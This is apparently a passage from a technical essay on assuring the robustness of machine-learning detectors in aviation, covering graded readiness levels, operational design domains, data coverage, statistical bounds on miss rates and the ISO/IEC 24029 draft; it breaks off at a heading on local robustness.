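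**The developer and the assessor agree the acceptance thresholds before testing.** A team that sets the thresholds after seeing the results can always pass. The agreement has to cover the kind of test as well as the thresholds. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier told Olechowski and colleagues that reviewers interpret the same readiness definition differently, so one demands a physical test while another would accept a simulation. For R2, the agreement should therefore state the required recall, the confidence level, the conditions and whether synthetic images count.

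**Test data and assessors are independent of the developers.** Dstl recommends an independent team with independent data for the most critical algorithms. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), from SCSC, a professional network for safety-critical systems, also describes a data set for independent assurance but allows it to overlap with the developers' data. R2 should exclude any overlap.

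Repeated attempts also weaken a test. Suppose a model slightly below the required standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team submits 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The assessor should record every attempt and replace the test images from time to time.

The rule must also specify whom the assessors are independent of. Babula and colleagues apply NASA's scale to a vibration model of the James Webb Space Telescope. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center ran its own simulations to check the contractor's results, but its review qualified only for level 2 because Goddard was managing the project. The same work by another NASA centre would have met the criteria for level 4. NASA also limits a review's contribution to 30% of a factor's grade, so a perfect review of work with no evidence yields a grade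 of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

**A level lapses after retraining or a sensor change.** In Dstl's view, any change to the data, algorithm or hardware requires new tests. Some of the old evidence may remain valid. If a team retrains a model on the same images, its count of images per condition is still correct, so R1 needs only a brief check. But the error rates for R2 and the bounds for R3 apply only to the old model. A new camera can undermine R1 as well, because the old images may not resemble the ones it records.

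Thales describes a military problem with this rule. If an enemy covers its tanks with vegetation overnight, a detector that worked yesterday will miss more of them today. Armed forces then need a new model quickly, and Thales considers repeating the full development cycle for each update infeasible. It wants industry and the authorities to develop faster methods that make the trade-off between safety and the mission explicit, and to report the resulting risk to military command.

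A lapsed level need not ground the aircraft. The rule prevents anyone from quietly transferring the old grade to the new model, but a commander could still accept the risk of flying an ungraded model, as long as the decision is recorded. Assessors could also keep a short re-test ready, though frequent use would expose it to the problem of repeated attempts. Someone must be responsible for each exception. At BP, 15 people have to sign before a project may proceed with an immature technology, while most of the organisations that Olechowski and colleagues studied had no formal procedure.

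### Objections to grading

Developers will work towards the grade and will be generous in grading their own systems. A manager at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that the person who favours a technology inevitably gives it a higher readiness level than everybody else does. Independent assessors and fixed thresholds prevent much of this, but a team can still raise its grade by shrinking the operational design domain until it excludes the difficult conditions. This is legitimate if the aircraft stays within the new limits, and it may even be the safest choice. It becomes misleading when the level appears in a brochure as "R3" without the words "clear daylight only", so nobody should publish a level without its conditions.

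It is uncertain whether such targets improve the final product. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 American defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached readiness level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. The others overran their development budgets by 32% on average and finished 20 months late. But the programmes that reached level 7 in time may have been easier, and other research they cite found no significant correlation between formal readiness assessments and programme performance. These results concern cost, schedule and general quality, so they are not direct evidence that a robustness grade would prevent accidents.

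A number can also create false confidence. Thales points out that trustworthiness has no units and that, strictly speaking, nobody can measure it. Babula and colleagues stress that NASA's credibility scale is not presented as a measure of credibility, and that a decision-maker should also receive the best estimate, its uncertainty and any caveats. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* similarly presents Sandia National Laboratories' scale for simulations as a communication tool that must include a discussion of the supporting evidence.

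The R levels need the same treatment. One detector may earn R2 with a required recall of 60% and another with 99%, so the label is useless to a buyer who doesn't know the threshold. R4 also isn't twice as good as R2. Reporting rules can reduce these misunderstandings, but a busy manager may still not read the attachment. An engineer at Bombardier said of readiness levels that "we generate lists" and "then pretty much use them listlessly".

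The most serious alternative is to replace the levels with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Many regulators already require one. A safety case works well for the aircraft that has a good monitor but no worst-case bound, because its developers can argue directly that the monitor makes the bound unnecessary. It can also include evidence against the system. Dstl advises assessors to try to make the system misbehave, and suspects that those who find no negative evidence have not looked hard enough.

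SCSC lists objectives for building such an argument, covering the computation, the architecture around it and the whole vehicle. One is that the system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training data. Developers must provide evidence that they have met each objective, or argue that a superficial treatment is enough for their application. They may choose their own methods, but must explain what words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" mean in their case.

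This flexibility makes safety cases hard to compare. Two suppliers could define "appropriate" differently, and a buyer would have to read both arguments in full to discover that only one had tested in haze. The approach is also immature for learned systems. SCSC does not yet consider its objectives "proven through use", and Dstl says the question of how much assurance is enough is unanswered.

The two approaches work better together. The safety case contains the argument for approval, and the profile summarises its evidence under the same headings for every supplier. Detector C would still score zero for the worst case, and its developers would have to explain in the safety case why the aircraft is safe without a worst-case bound.

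## Evidence that the operating conditions are defined and the data cover them

R1 requires a written operational design domain and data that demonstrably cover it, with no threshold for performance.

### From the aircraft's task to a list of parameters

EASA expects applicants to define these conditions but does not prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose one from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). It has five steps:

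1. The developers write a concept of operations, a plain description of the users, their tasks and typical scenarios, including some in which the system is outside its limits.
2. They list the operating conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the operational domain.
3. They break the system down into functions and mark those that a learned model will perform.
4. They write the operational design domain, which in EASA's usage belongs to the learned part alone.
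5. They use it to help choose the model's inputs.

The list is a table in which each row names a parameter, its range and unit, its expected distribution, the sensor that supplies it, and whether the range is included or excluded. Including a range means the system works there in every combination with the other included ranges. In an excluded range, the crew must not use the system or must switch it off. The method treats any parameter missing from the table as irrelevant, and the developers have to check that assumption.

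Werner and colleagues tried the method on a collision-avoidance system that receives positions by GPS and radio instead of through a camera. The example shows how the aircraft's operating limits determine what the data must cover. The system's vertical model needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute and the model looks 60 seconds ahead, so the data must cover differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction. The table also shows two generous assumptions that a reviewer could challenge, namely that the pilot reacts in zero seconds and that the GPS has no error.

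For a camera that detects traffic, part of the table might look like this. The values are illustrative.

| Parameter | Included values | Source for the distribution | Requirement on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun angle | Sun at least 5° above the horizon, in any direction | Planned routes and flying hours | Sun in the frame, just outside it and behind the camera |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | Weather records along the routes | Images in every band from 5 km to clear air |
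| Distance to intruder | 0.5 to 3 km | Recorded traffic | Aircraft from 13 to 78 pixels wide |
| Background | Sky, cloud, land, water | Planned altitudes and terrain | Intruders above, on and below the horizon |
| Sensor state | Clean or slightly dirty lens, no ice | Maintenance records | Dirt, vibration blur, poor exposure |

The pixel widths come from geometry. An object of width W at distance d appears f·W/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera with 4,096 pixels across a 60° field of view has a focal length of about 3,550 pixels, so an aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, seen head-on, appears 13 pixels wide at 3 km.

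In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of translation to a camera that finds the runway during landing. They start with six parameters for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of up to 10° either way. They then narrow the conditions several times. A detector cannot easily tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they require the aircraft to be on the approach to only one. Their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they also limit the system to clear daylight.

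The last restriction makes where an aircraft may land depend on a software tool. It is acceptable only if the aircraft's designers agree to it, and Cappi and colleagues say that restrictions must go back to the system level for negotiation. Such a restriction can exclude a lot of traffic. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) note in *LARD 2.0*, an enlarged version of the same runway data set, that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, while the original data set had only single-runway airports.

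A table of independent ranges also cannot represent conditions that depend on each other, as Werner and colleagues acknowledge. Bougacha and colleagues address this by dividing the approach into segments. They allow 30° of roll beyond 4,500 metres from the runway but only 10° within 2,500 metres, where a steep bank would be unrealistic.

The training data may extend beyond the permitted conditions. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the limits and a second also on runways slightly outside them. Of 8,178 runways just outside, the first found 4,632 and the second 7,808. The wider training lowered mAP@0.5 inside the limits from 0.967 to 0.870, but mostly because the scoring counted correct detections outside the limits as false alarms. An aircraft that drifts slightly off its approach would be safer with the second detector, as long as another function reports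 the drift.

### Completeness, representativeness and label accuracy

Completeness, representativeness and label accuracy each need a separate check. Cappi and colleagues call a data set complete if it covers the operational design domain according to stated criteria, and representative if each parameter's distribution also matches the specified one. They define label accuracy as the agreement between the recorded answer and the true one.

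To check completeness, a reviewer sorts the images into bins for each parameter and looks for empty ones. Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions in their training set and found that they spanned the whole permitted approach. Checking for images outside the defined conditions is just as necessary. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that only 7,868 of the data set's 12,212 training images, or 64%, were inside the permitted approach, and removed the rest. A data set can cover the whole approach and still include images outside it, so counting all 12,212 images as evidence would overstate the amount by more than half.

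Representativeness is harder to show, because someone has to know the true distribution. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, report that MLEAP, a research project initiated by EASA, ran into this difficulty. Cappi and colleagues compared their training set with their test set, assuming that the test set was faithful to the intended conditions. Agreement between two sets from the same generator is weak evidence that either represents real flights. In their small set of real images, runways lay further towards the bottom right than in the generated images, apparently because of where the cameras were placed in the cockpit.

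Werner and colleagues left most of the distributions in their table blank, to be filled in when the data are available. If developers then copy the distributions from the data, the two will match automatically and comparing them will be worthless. The distributions should come from an independent source, such as weather records.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If haze occurs in 2% of flying, a representative set of 10,000 images has only 200 with haze, which may be too few to cover different distances and backgrounds. Durand and colleagues recommend including rare cases and weighting them by how likely they are in operation. The developers could collect 2,000 hazy images and still give haze a weight of 0.02 in the average.

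Labels need checking even when software produces them. The public database of runway corners that Bougacha and colleagues used is typically wrong by a few metres, enough to make a label unusable. They corrected it separately for each image source by placing a virtual camera above every runway end and locating the painted markings. Labels for real images can have other errors. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) computed these labels from GPS positions, so a label can mark a runway hidden behind cloud.

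When a target is small, even a slight error of this kind matters. If a label is displaced sideways by more than a third of the aircraft's width, a perfect detection has an intersection over union with the label of less than 0.5 and counts as a miss. For the 11-metre aircraft at 3 km, a camera misalignment of 0.07° is enough to cause this. A reviewer can estimate the error by having people redraw the boxes on a random sample of images.

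### Why neighbouring frames must stay together

A camera recording ten frames a second produces many nearly identical images. If a developer shuffles all the frames and sets 20% aside for testing, the frames just before and after a test frame each have an 80% chance of being in the training set, so 96% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour there. The detector can then score well by memorising the scene. If it detects 95% of aircraft in familiar scenes and 70% in new ones, its test score will be close to 95%.

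The remedy is to assign whole groups of related images to one set or the other. Dario and colleagues split their data by runway, with 22 runways for training and five for validation, because images of the same runway are too similar to divide between the sets. Bougacha and colleagues split by airport. For a traffic detector, the smallest sensible unit is a whole flight, and a stricter split would also keep each location and each individual intruder aircraft in one set. Splitting by group makes the test harder and the effective sample smaller. A hundred flights of 1,000 frames each are closer to a hundred independent observations than to 100,000, which matters because R2 requires error rates with stated confidence.

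### Counting combinations

Separate counts for each parameter can hide gaps. A data set might have many images with haze and many with low sun but none with both. But if the table has eight parameters with four bins each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and collecting 100 images of each would take more than six million images.

Pairwise coverage, which needs fewer images, requires every pair of values from two different parameters to occur together at least once. Eight parameters with four values each form 28 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 448 pairs of values to cover. Each image covers 28 of them, and 32 well-chosen images can cover all 448.

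Pairwise coverage means that every pair of listed conditions appears together in at least one image, so checking for it would expose the missing images of haze with low sun. But 32 images are too few to show how often the detector fails, and they leave out most larger combinations. There are 3,584 combinations of three values, and one image covers 56, so 32 images cover at most half of them. The data could still lack an image that combines haze, low sun and a background of water, even though glare from the water might be what makes the other two dangerous. The images in a bin may also not cover its full range. If one bin runs from 5 to 10 km of visibility, every image in it might come from a day with 9 km.

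A sensible R1 requirement would therefore combine pairwise coverage, a minimum number of separate flights per pair, and a list of larger combinations that engineers have identified as hazardous. The developers should remove pairs that cannot occur, such as a high sun at night, and record the reason. Otherwise an empty bin could mean either that the pair is impossible or that the data are missing.

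### What synthetic images can contribute

Real images of rare conditions are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, but a simulator can produce labelled ones on request. Chigot and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace institute ISAE-SUPAERO, measured the benefit of simulated images for runway detection at night. They had 1,000 real training images, all taken by day, and generated 10,000 more with the simulator X-Plane 12, half of them night scenes. They tested on 200 real images taken by day and 200 taken by night, from eight airports that do not appear in the training data. The scores are mAP@0.5:0.95 on a scale from 0 to 100.

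| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic only | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, with extra training to make the network treat real and synthetic runways alike | 67.50 | 43.75 |

Synthetic images almost tripled the night score, though it stayed far below the day score. It is less clear that the darkness of the images caused the gain, because the synthetic set also covered 199 airports, against 19 in the real one, and Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained only on synthetic daytime images. Eight airports are also a small sample.

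A network can learn the visual style of the simulator that produced its training images. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on images from five sources, including X-Plane and Google Earth. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, while the one trained on all five sources had the best average. The study compared only synthetic images, so it does not prove that detectors trained on X-Plane fail on real ones, and the results of Chigot and colleagues suggest that they need not. But a good score on images from the training simulator is weak evidence of performance on images from any other source. The same caution applies to aircraft detectors trained and tested on *AVOIDDS*, because all its images come from X-Plane 11.

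Synthetic images need stronger justification in the test set than in the training set. A poor training image tends to lower the score on a test with real images, and the developers will notice the drop. A test image that is too easy raises the score and hides a failure. Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator, and Cappi and colleagues leave justifying their synthetic images to future work.

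Developers can use a paired comparison to check whether simulated images are as hard for the detector as real ones. They photograph real encounters, recreate each one in the simulator with the same geometry, light and weather, and run the detector on both versions. If it misses 40 of 200 aircraft in real haze but only 10 of 200 in the simulated copies, the simulated haze is too easy and the simulator's hazy images should not count towards a test, though they might still be useful for training. The comparison has to include the rare conditions, because a simulator that reproduces clear air well may still render haze badly. The developers therefore need some real images of each rare condition.

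### Conditions that nobody listed

These checks all compare the data with the list, so they cannot reveal a relevant condition that the list omits. Suppose smoke from a distant wildfire turns the sky orange while visibility stays above 5 km. Every parameter in the illustrative table is within its range, and every bin may be full, yet the data may contain no images of an orange sky. The problem is worse with neural networks because they learn their own cues. Cappi and colleagues give the example of tyre marks, which may help a model recognise a runway but are faint or absent on some runways.

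The usual response is expert hazard analysis. Werner and colleagues suggest dividing the environment into layers and following the signal along its whole path. For a camera, this means asking what could alter the light at its source, at the intruder's surface, in the air, at the lens and in the electronics. Asking what could change the light's colour might well have led someone to think of smoke. Independent experts then review the list, but they can add only the conditions they think of.

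Flight data can supply conditions that experts overlook. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the operational design domain from recordings. They surround each recorded condition i with a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall score of a new condition x is

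α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − αᵢ(x)),

and x is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold set with recordings held back for the purpose. Two nearby recordings that contribute 0.6 each give a score of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The resulting region can have any shape, so it captures dependencies that a table of ranges cannot.

The method still works only with parameters that somebody chose to record. If the recordings include visibility but not colour, the orange sky will look like an ordinary day in the data. Rare conditions may also be missing from the recordings. If a condition has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each flight hour, 500 hours of recordings have a 39% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 hours. Werner and colleagues add that EASA's guidance does not make clear whether an applicant may derive the domain from data at all. They use existing data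 to find new parameters for the experts' list, which seems safer.

The remaining defence is to reject unfamiliar inputs in flight. Dario and colleagues, for example, flag any image whose brightness, saturation, amount of edges or entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) is extreme compared with the training images. An orange sky might well trigger such a check, and engineers could then add smoke to the list. An airship on a clear day probably would not, because it fills too few pixels to change any of these properties much.

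## Evidence from measured performance under natural disturbances

R2 requires an error rate, with a stated confidence, for each condition in the operational design domain. An independent team measures the rates on data the developers have never used and compares them with limits agreed before the test.

### Misses, false alarms and position errors

A missed detection is an aircraft in view that the detector fails to report, so the miss rate is one minus the recall. A false alarm is a report of an aircraft where there is none. Localisation error is the difference between the reported and true positions.

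False alarms are best counted per flight hour, because nobody can count the places in an empty sky where an aircraft might have been. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so an error in one frame out of 10,000 means about 11 false alarms an hour. Requiring a detection to last for several frames removes brief false alarms but not persistent ones. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. The network would probably have made the same mistake in the next frame.

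Errors in the position and size of a predicted box have different effects. With the camera from the previous section, an aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is 13 pixels wide at 3 km. Shifting the box by one pixel changes the direction by 0.016°, which is less than a metre at that distance. If the system estimates distance from apparent size, making the box one pixel too wide makes the estimate about 7%, or 210 metres, too short. Intersection over union combines both errors in one score, but a collision-avoidance controller needs a separate measure of each.

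The safety requirement determines which errors count. If an avoidance manoeuvre takes 20 seconds and the intruder approaches at 100 metres per second, the aircraft must detect it at least 2 km away. An encounter therefore counts as a failure if the detector has not reported the intruder steadily by a range of 2 km. A missed frame at 3 km does no harm. If the same detector only feeds a pilot's display, the number of false alarms per hour may matter more, because a pilot who receives 11 an hour will soon ignore the display. Mean average precision does not measure either steady detection by a required range or false alarms per hour.

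MLEAP, a study of how to approve machine learning in aviation, found this mismatch. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the study for EASA between 2022 and 2024, with European Union funding. The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the consortium's opinions, which are not necessarily EASA's. One test case used networks that imitate the command table of a collision-avoidance system for drones. If an intruder approaches head-on, a left turn and a right turn may both resolve the conflict, but a network still loses a mark if it chooses the turn that is not in the table.

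A high score can also conceal serious errors. In *MLEAP Final report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues ask how the errors of a model with 95% accuracy are distributed. Even the required figure may be unclear. In slides for the project's closing conference, EASA (2024) gives the target for a detector of aircraft damage as about 90% accuracy in a table of requirements and as more than 95% two slides later, so a detector with 92% accuracy would meet the first target but not the second.

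### How much a test without a miss can prove

Let p be the probability that the detector misses an intruder in one encounter. If n encounters are independent, the probability of no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

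p ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 500 independent encounters without a miss support a claim that the detector's miss rate is at most 0.6%. The confidence level means that the method sets the bound too low in at most one test in 20. It is not the probability that this detector meets the limit.

The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the target for a major failure, therefore takes about 300,000 hours without failure. Demonstrating the target for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, takes about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

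Staging or simulating encounters instead of waiting for them saves much of this time. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft meets an intruder on a collision course once every 100 flight hours. A limit of 10⁻⁵ misses per hour then allows a miss rate of 0.1% per encounter, which 3,000 encounters without a miss would support. That many encounters would take 300,000 flight hours to occur naturally. The developers would need separate evidence for the encounter rate, and the staged encounters would have to be as difficult as natural ones. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test would still need 30 million encounters. R2 alone therefore cannot support a claim at the catastrophic level, and the rest of the aircraft has to contain some of the misses.

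A test that permits no misses needs the fewest encounters, but it is more likely than a longer test to reject a good detector. To support a claim that a detector misses at most 1% of intruders, an assessor needs about 300 encounters with no misses, 470 with one, 630 with two or 1,050 with five. A detector that truly misses 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing the shortest test and a 57% chance of passing the longest, which allows up to five misses. Both tests give the buyer the same protection against a bad detector.

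Reporting each condition separately requires more encounters. If the 500 encounters are divided equally among five kinds of weather, a result with no misses supports a bound no tighter than 3% on the miss rate in each. Separate reporting also raises the chance that at least one bound is too low. With ten independent conditions and 95% bounds, that chance can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in all ten bounds together can allow each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. Supporting a bound of 0.6% then takes about 880 encounters per condition without a miss.

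### Why an hour of video is not 108,000 trials

Neighbouring video frames are too similar to count as independent trials. If a detector makes no mistakes in an hour of video, it is therefore wrong to put all 108,000 frames into the formula and conclude that the miss rate is at most 0.003%.

If the hour contains 12 encounters of 30 seconds each, an intruder is in view in only 10,800 frames. Counting each encounter once gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%, about 8,000 times the first figure.

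A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the frames are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same encounter. With 900 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,800 frames are worth 24 independent trials. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces them to about 1,080. But a test without misses provides no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. Counting encounters is the safer default.

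Encounters can also be correlated. Twelve encounters on one hazy afternoon share the same air, sun and dirt on the lens, so they provide little more evidence about haze than one encounter would. If a test has some misses, the assessor can draw whole flights at random, with repeats, and recalculate the miss rate thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence limit that allows for similarities between encounters on the same flight.

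### Graded tests and the breaking point

Separate results for "clear" and "fog" do not show how performance changes between them. A graded test increases one disturbance in steps while keeping the scene the same. The fog experiment by Levy Birkental and colleagues was a test of this kind. It found large performance losses in light to moderate fog, which suggests that the steps should be smallest in that range.

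The severity should be in physical units, so that engineers can compare it with conditions in flight.

| Disturbance | What to increase | A common flaw in simulated versions |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Movement of the image during exposure, in pixels | Equal blur in all directions, although vibration may have a main direction |
| Noise | Darkness of the scene and gain of the sensor | The same noise in bright and dark areas |
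| Fog | Loss of visibility, in kilometres | The same fog at every distance |
| Rain | Rainfall in millimetres per hour, and drops on the lens | Streaks in the air but a clean lens |
| Glare | Closeness of the sun to the centre of the view, in degrees | Brightening a finished image, which leaves detail that a saturated sensor would lose |
| Sensor faults | Number of dead pixels, lost frames or frozen frames | Scoring each frame alone, so that a frozen image still looks correct |

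The units also make it easier to spot unrealistic tests. If vibration turns the camera at 10° per second during a five-millisecond exposure, the image moves by three pixels, almost a quarter of the width of the 13-pixel aircraft. A test that stopped at one pixel of blur would therefore be too easy.

The result to report is the worst severity at which the detector still meets the requirement with the agreed confidence. In this invented example, each step has 500 independent encounters and the permitted miss rate is 5%:

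| Visibility | Misses | Measured miss rate | 95% upper bound | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | Yes |
| 10 km | 11 | 2.2% | 3.6% | Yes |
| 7 km | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% | No |
| 5 km | 34 | 6.8% | 9.0% | No |

The measured rates suggest that the detector works down to 7 km, but the evidence supports only 10 km. If the miss rate at 7 km stayed the same over 2,000 encounters, the upper bound would fall to 4.8% and the detector would pass there too. At 5 km, more data would not help unless the measured rate were a statistical accident, so the developers would have to improve the detector or restrict where it may operate.

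The test should continue beyond the point where the system fails, to show how quickly the miss rate rises. A slow rise gives the crew some margin if the weather report is slightly wrong, but if the rate jumps from 4% to 60% as visibility drops from 7 to 6 km, the same error could be fatal.

### Testing a detector on photographs of aircraft

MLEAP tested the damage detector, which is meant to find dents in photographs of aircraft, under graded disturbances. The detector is a YOLOv5 network trained first on about 330,000 everyday photographs and then on 3,695 images from Airbus. The tests, described in EASA's report, used 522 images with changes in brightness and three forms of blur: horizontal, vertical and in all directions.

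The blur scale runs from 0 to 9, and the standard deviation of the Gaussian function at each level is one tenth of the level number. The scale can show whether performance declines smoothly. To decide whether level 6 matters, a maintenance engineer would also need to know how much hand movement or focusing error it represents.

The detector had difficulty even with unaltered images. Its average precision on the full test set was 54% for one class of dent and 69% for the other, which the consortium acknowledges is considerably short of the project's targets. A detector with these results fails R2 without any added blur.

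Comparing two versions of the network shows why results need to be reported separately for each class. To reduce the computation needed for a mathematical analysis, the consortium replaced one simple function inside the network and retrained it. On a smaller test set, average precision rose from 52% to 80% for the first class of dent but fell from 67% to 15% for the second. The mean of the two fell only from 60% to 47%, so an inspector who saw only the mean would not know that the new version had become almost useless for the second class.

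Small samples make such comparisons uncertain. For another analysis, the consortium drew 48 test images at random, which contained 105 boxes. The detector classified 61 of the boxes correctly, including 6 of the 14 for the second class of dent. Even if those 14 boxes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 18% to 71%.

False-alarm figures are also easy to misread. The report states that the detector classifies 67% of the background as one type of dent, but 67% is probably the share of false alarms that were given that label. YOLOv5's standard chart divides each column by its total, and the background column contains only false alarms. A share like this does not show how often false alarms occur, since a detector with only three in a year would also have 67% if two of them were given that label.

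Another experiment supports the rule that retraining cancels an R2 grade. The consortium trained a classifier of heartbeat recordings repeatedly, leaving out a different training example each time. Training accuracy varied by about 1% either way, but test accuracy varied by about 10%. The missing example may not be the cause, since random differences between training runs can have a similar effect. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that a model retrained on nearly the same data will perform like the old one.

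### Why theoretical bounds rarely help

EASA asks applicants for quantifiable guarantees of generalisation and for a check against test data. MLEAP therefore calculated several published generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on the gap between sample error and true error, for three aviation systems. The consortium could compute four of these bounds for all three systems, and the table gives the tightest of the four.

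| System | Parameters | Tightest bound before training | Tightest bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage detector | 7 million | 2,250 | 15 |
| Speech recogniser for air traffic control | 310 million | 810 | 7 |
| Drone collision avoidance | 13,000 per network | 0.02 | 0.008 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that two error rates differ by no more than 15 is worthless. The consortium calls such bounds vacuous and estimates that a tight bound would require more than a billion training examples.

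One of the four, McAllester's bound, shows where the difficulty comes from. With probability at least 1 − ε, the true error exceeds the training error by no more than

√[(K + ln(1/ε) + (5/2)·ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)],

where N is the number of training examples. K measures how far training has moved the model from a starting assumption that the developers made without seeing the data. With the 3,695 Airbus images and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 requires K to be no more than about 42. Spread over 7 million parameters, this allows each one a contribution of 0.000006. A network that has learned anything useful will normally exceed it by a wide margin.

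The collision-avoidance networks did well because they are small and each had more than 13 million training examples. The method worked best on their task, but it was also needed least there, because the networks were compressing an existing table and the correct answer for every entry was already known. Even on this task, a small average error does not guarantee the right command. The networks estimate a score for each possible turn and choose the turn with the lowest score. If the two lowest scores differ by 1%, errors of slightly more than half a per cent in opposite directions can reverse the choice.

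Another bound on MLEAP's list is more useful than the consortium suggests. It applies to data held back from training, and its margin is

2C·ln(M/δ)/(3N) + √(2γ²·ln(M/δ)/N).

Here N is the number of held-back images, 1 − δ is the confidence, and C and γ² limit the size and variance of the errors. M is the number of candidate models, which the developers must fix before anyone looks at the held-back data. The consortium counted every function the network could represent, which makes M infinite, and so dismissed this bound. An assessor testing one finished model can set M to 1. For a right-or-wrong score on 10,000 independent images, C is 1, γ² is at most 1/4, and the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points. If the developers use those images to choose among 1,000 models, the margin rises to 2.3 points.

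This formula does not include the number of parameters, so a test on held-back images works as well for a network with 310 million parameters as for one with 13,000, provided the images are independent and resemble those in service.

Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing theoretical bounds with statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In its basic form, it guarantees this rate only on average over all inputs. If 2% of the inputs came from haze and the rest from clear air, the sets could contain the correct answer for 97% of the clear inputs and none of the hazy ones, and still meet the 95% rate.

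### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods an assessor could use but sets no pass mark. Part 2 covers formal proof, which belongs to R3.

Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series, which covers statistical methods, was still a draft in spring 2026, so its requirements could change. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025) dates from December 2025. The British standards body, BSI (2026), released it for comment under the same title in February 2026, and its Finnish counterpart, SFS, accepted comments until 6 April. The draft agrees with MLEAP, but this does not give either one fully independent support, because Numalis took part in MLEAP and also edits the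 ISO/IEC series.

Under the draft, developers list the disturbances they expect, justify a threshold for each and keep the test data as independent of the training data as practical. They then measure the effect of each disturbance, separately where possible, and of meaningful combinations. Haze and low sun, for example, would need to be tested both separately and together. Developers should check performance again after moving the network to its final hardware.

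The draft describes two ways to compare normal and disturbed data. In the first, each normal image is paired with one that differs only in the disturbance, such as the same scene in fog. In the second, the normal and disturbed images form two separate sets. Matched pairs give clearer evidence, because a drop in recall between separate sets might result from smaller aircraft or busier backgrounds rather than the fog. Separate sets are often the only choice for real images, since a test team can't fly the same encounter twice in different weather.

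Two of the draft's rules would be too weak for R2. If developers set no threshold at the start, they may set one during development after measuring a baseline, so they could choose a threshold that their model already meets.

The other weak rule, in the method based on loss of performance, counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. If the permitted drop is five percentage points, a detector whose recall falls from 99% to 93% in fog fails, while one whose recall falls from 60% to 58% passes, even though it misses six times as many aircraft in fog. ISO/IEC also prescribes no sample size or confidence level, so a developer could meet the threshold by luck on 20 foggy images. An assessor using the draft for R2 would have to add a maximum miss rate for each condition and a minimum number of independent encounters.

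## Evidence from worst-case analysis

R3 requires a statement about every input in a named perturbation set, for example that no change of up to 1% in any pixel alters the answer for a given image. Testing can rarely settle such a claim because the set is usually too large. A 32 × 32 greyscale image has 1,024 pixels, and if each can change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, the set contains 5¹⁰²⁴ images, a number with 716 digits. The analyst therefore has to prove the claim mathematically.

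### Local robustness

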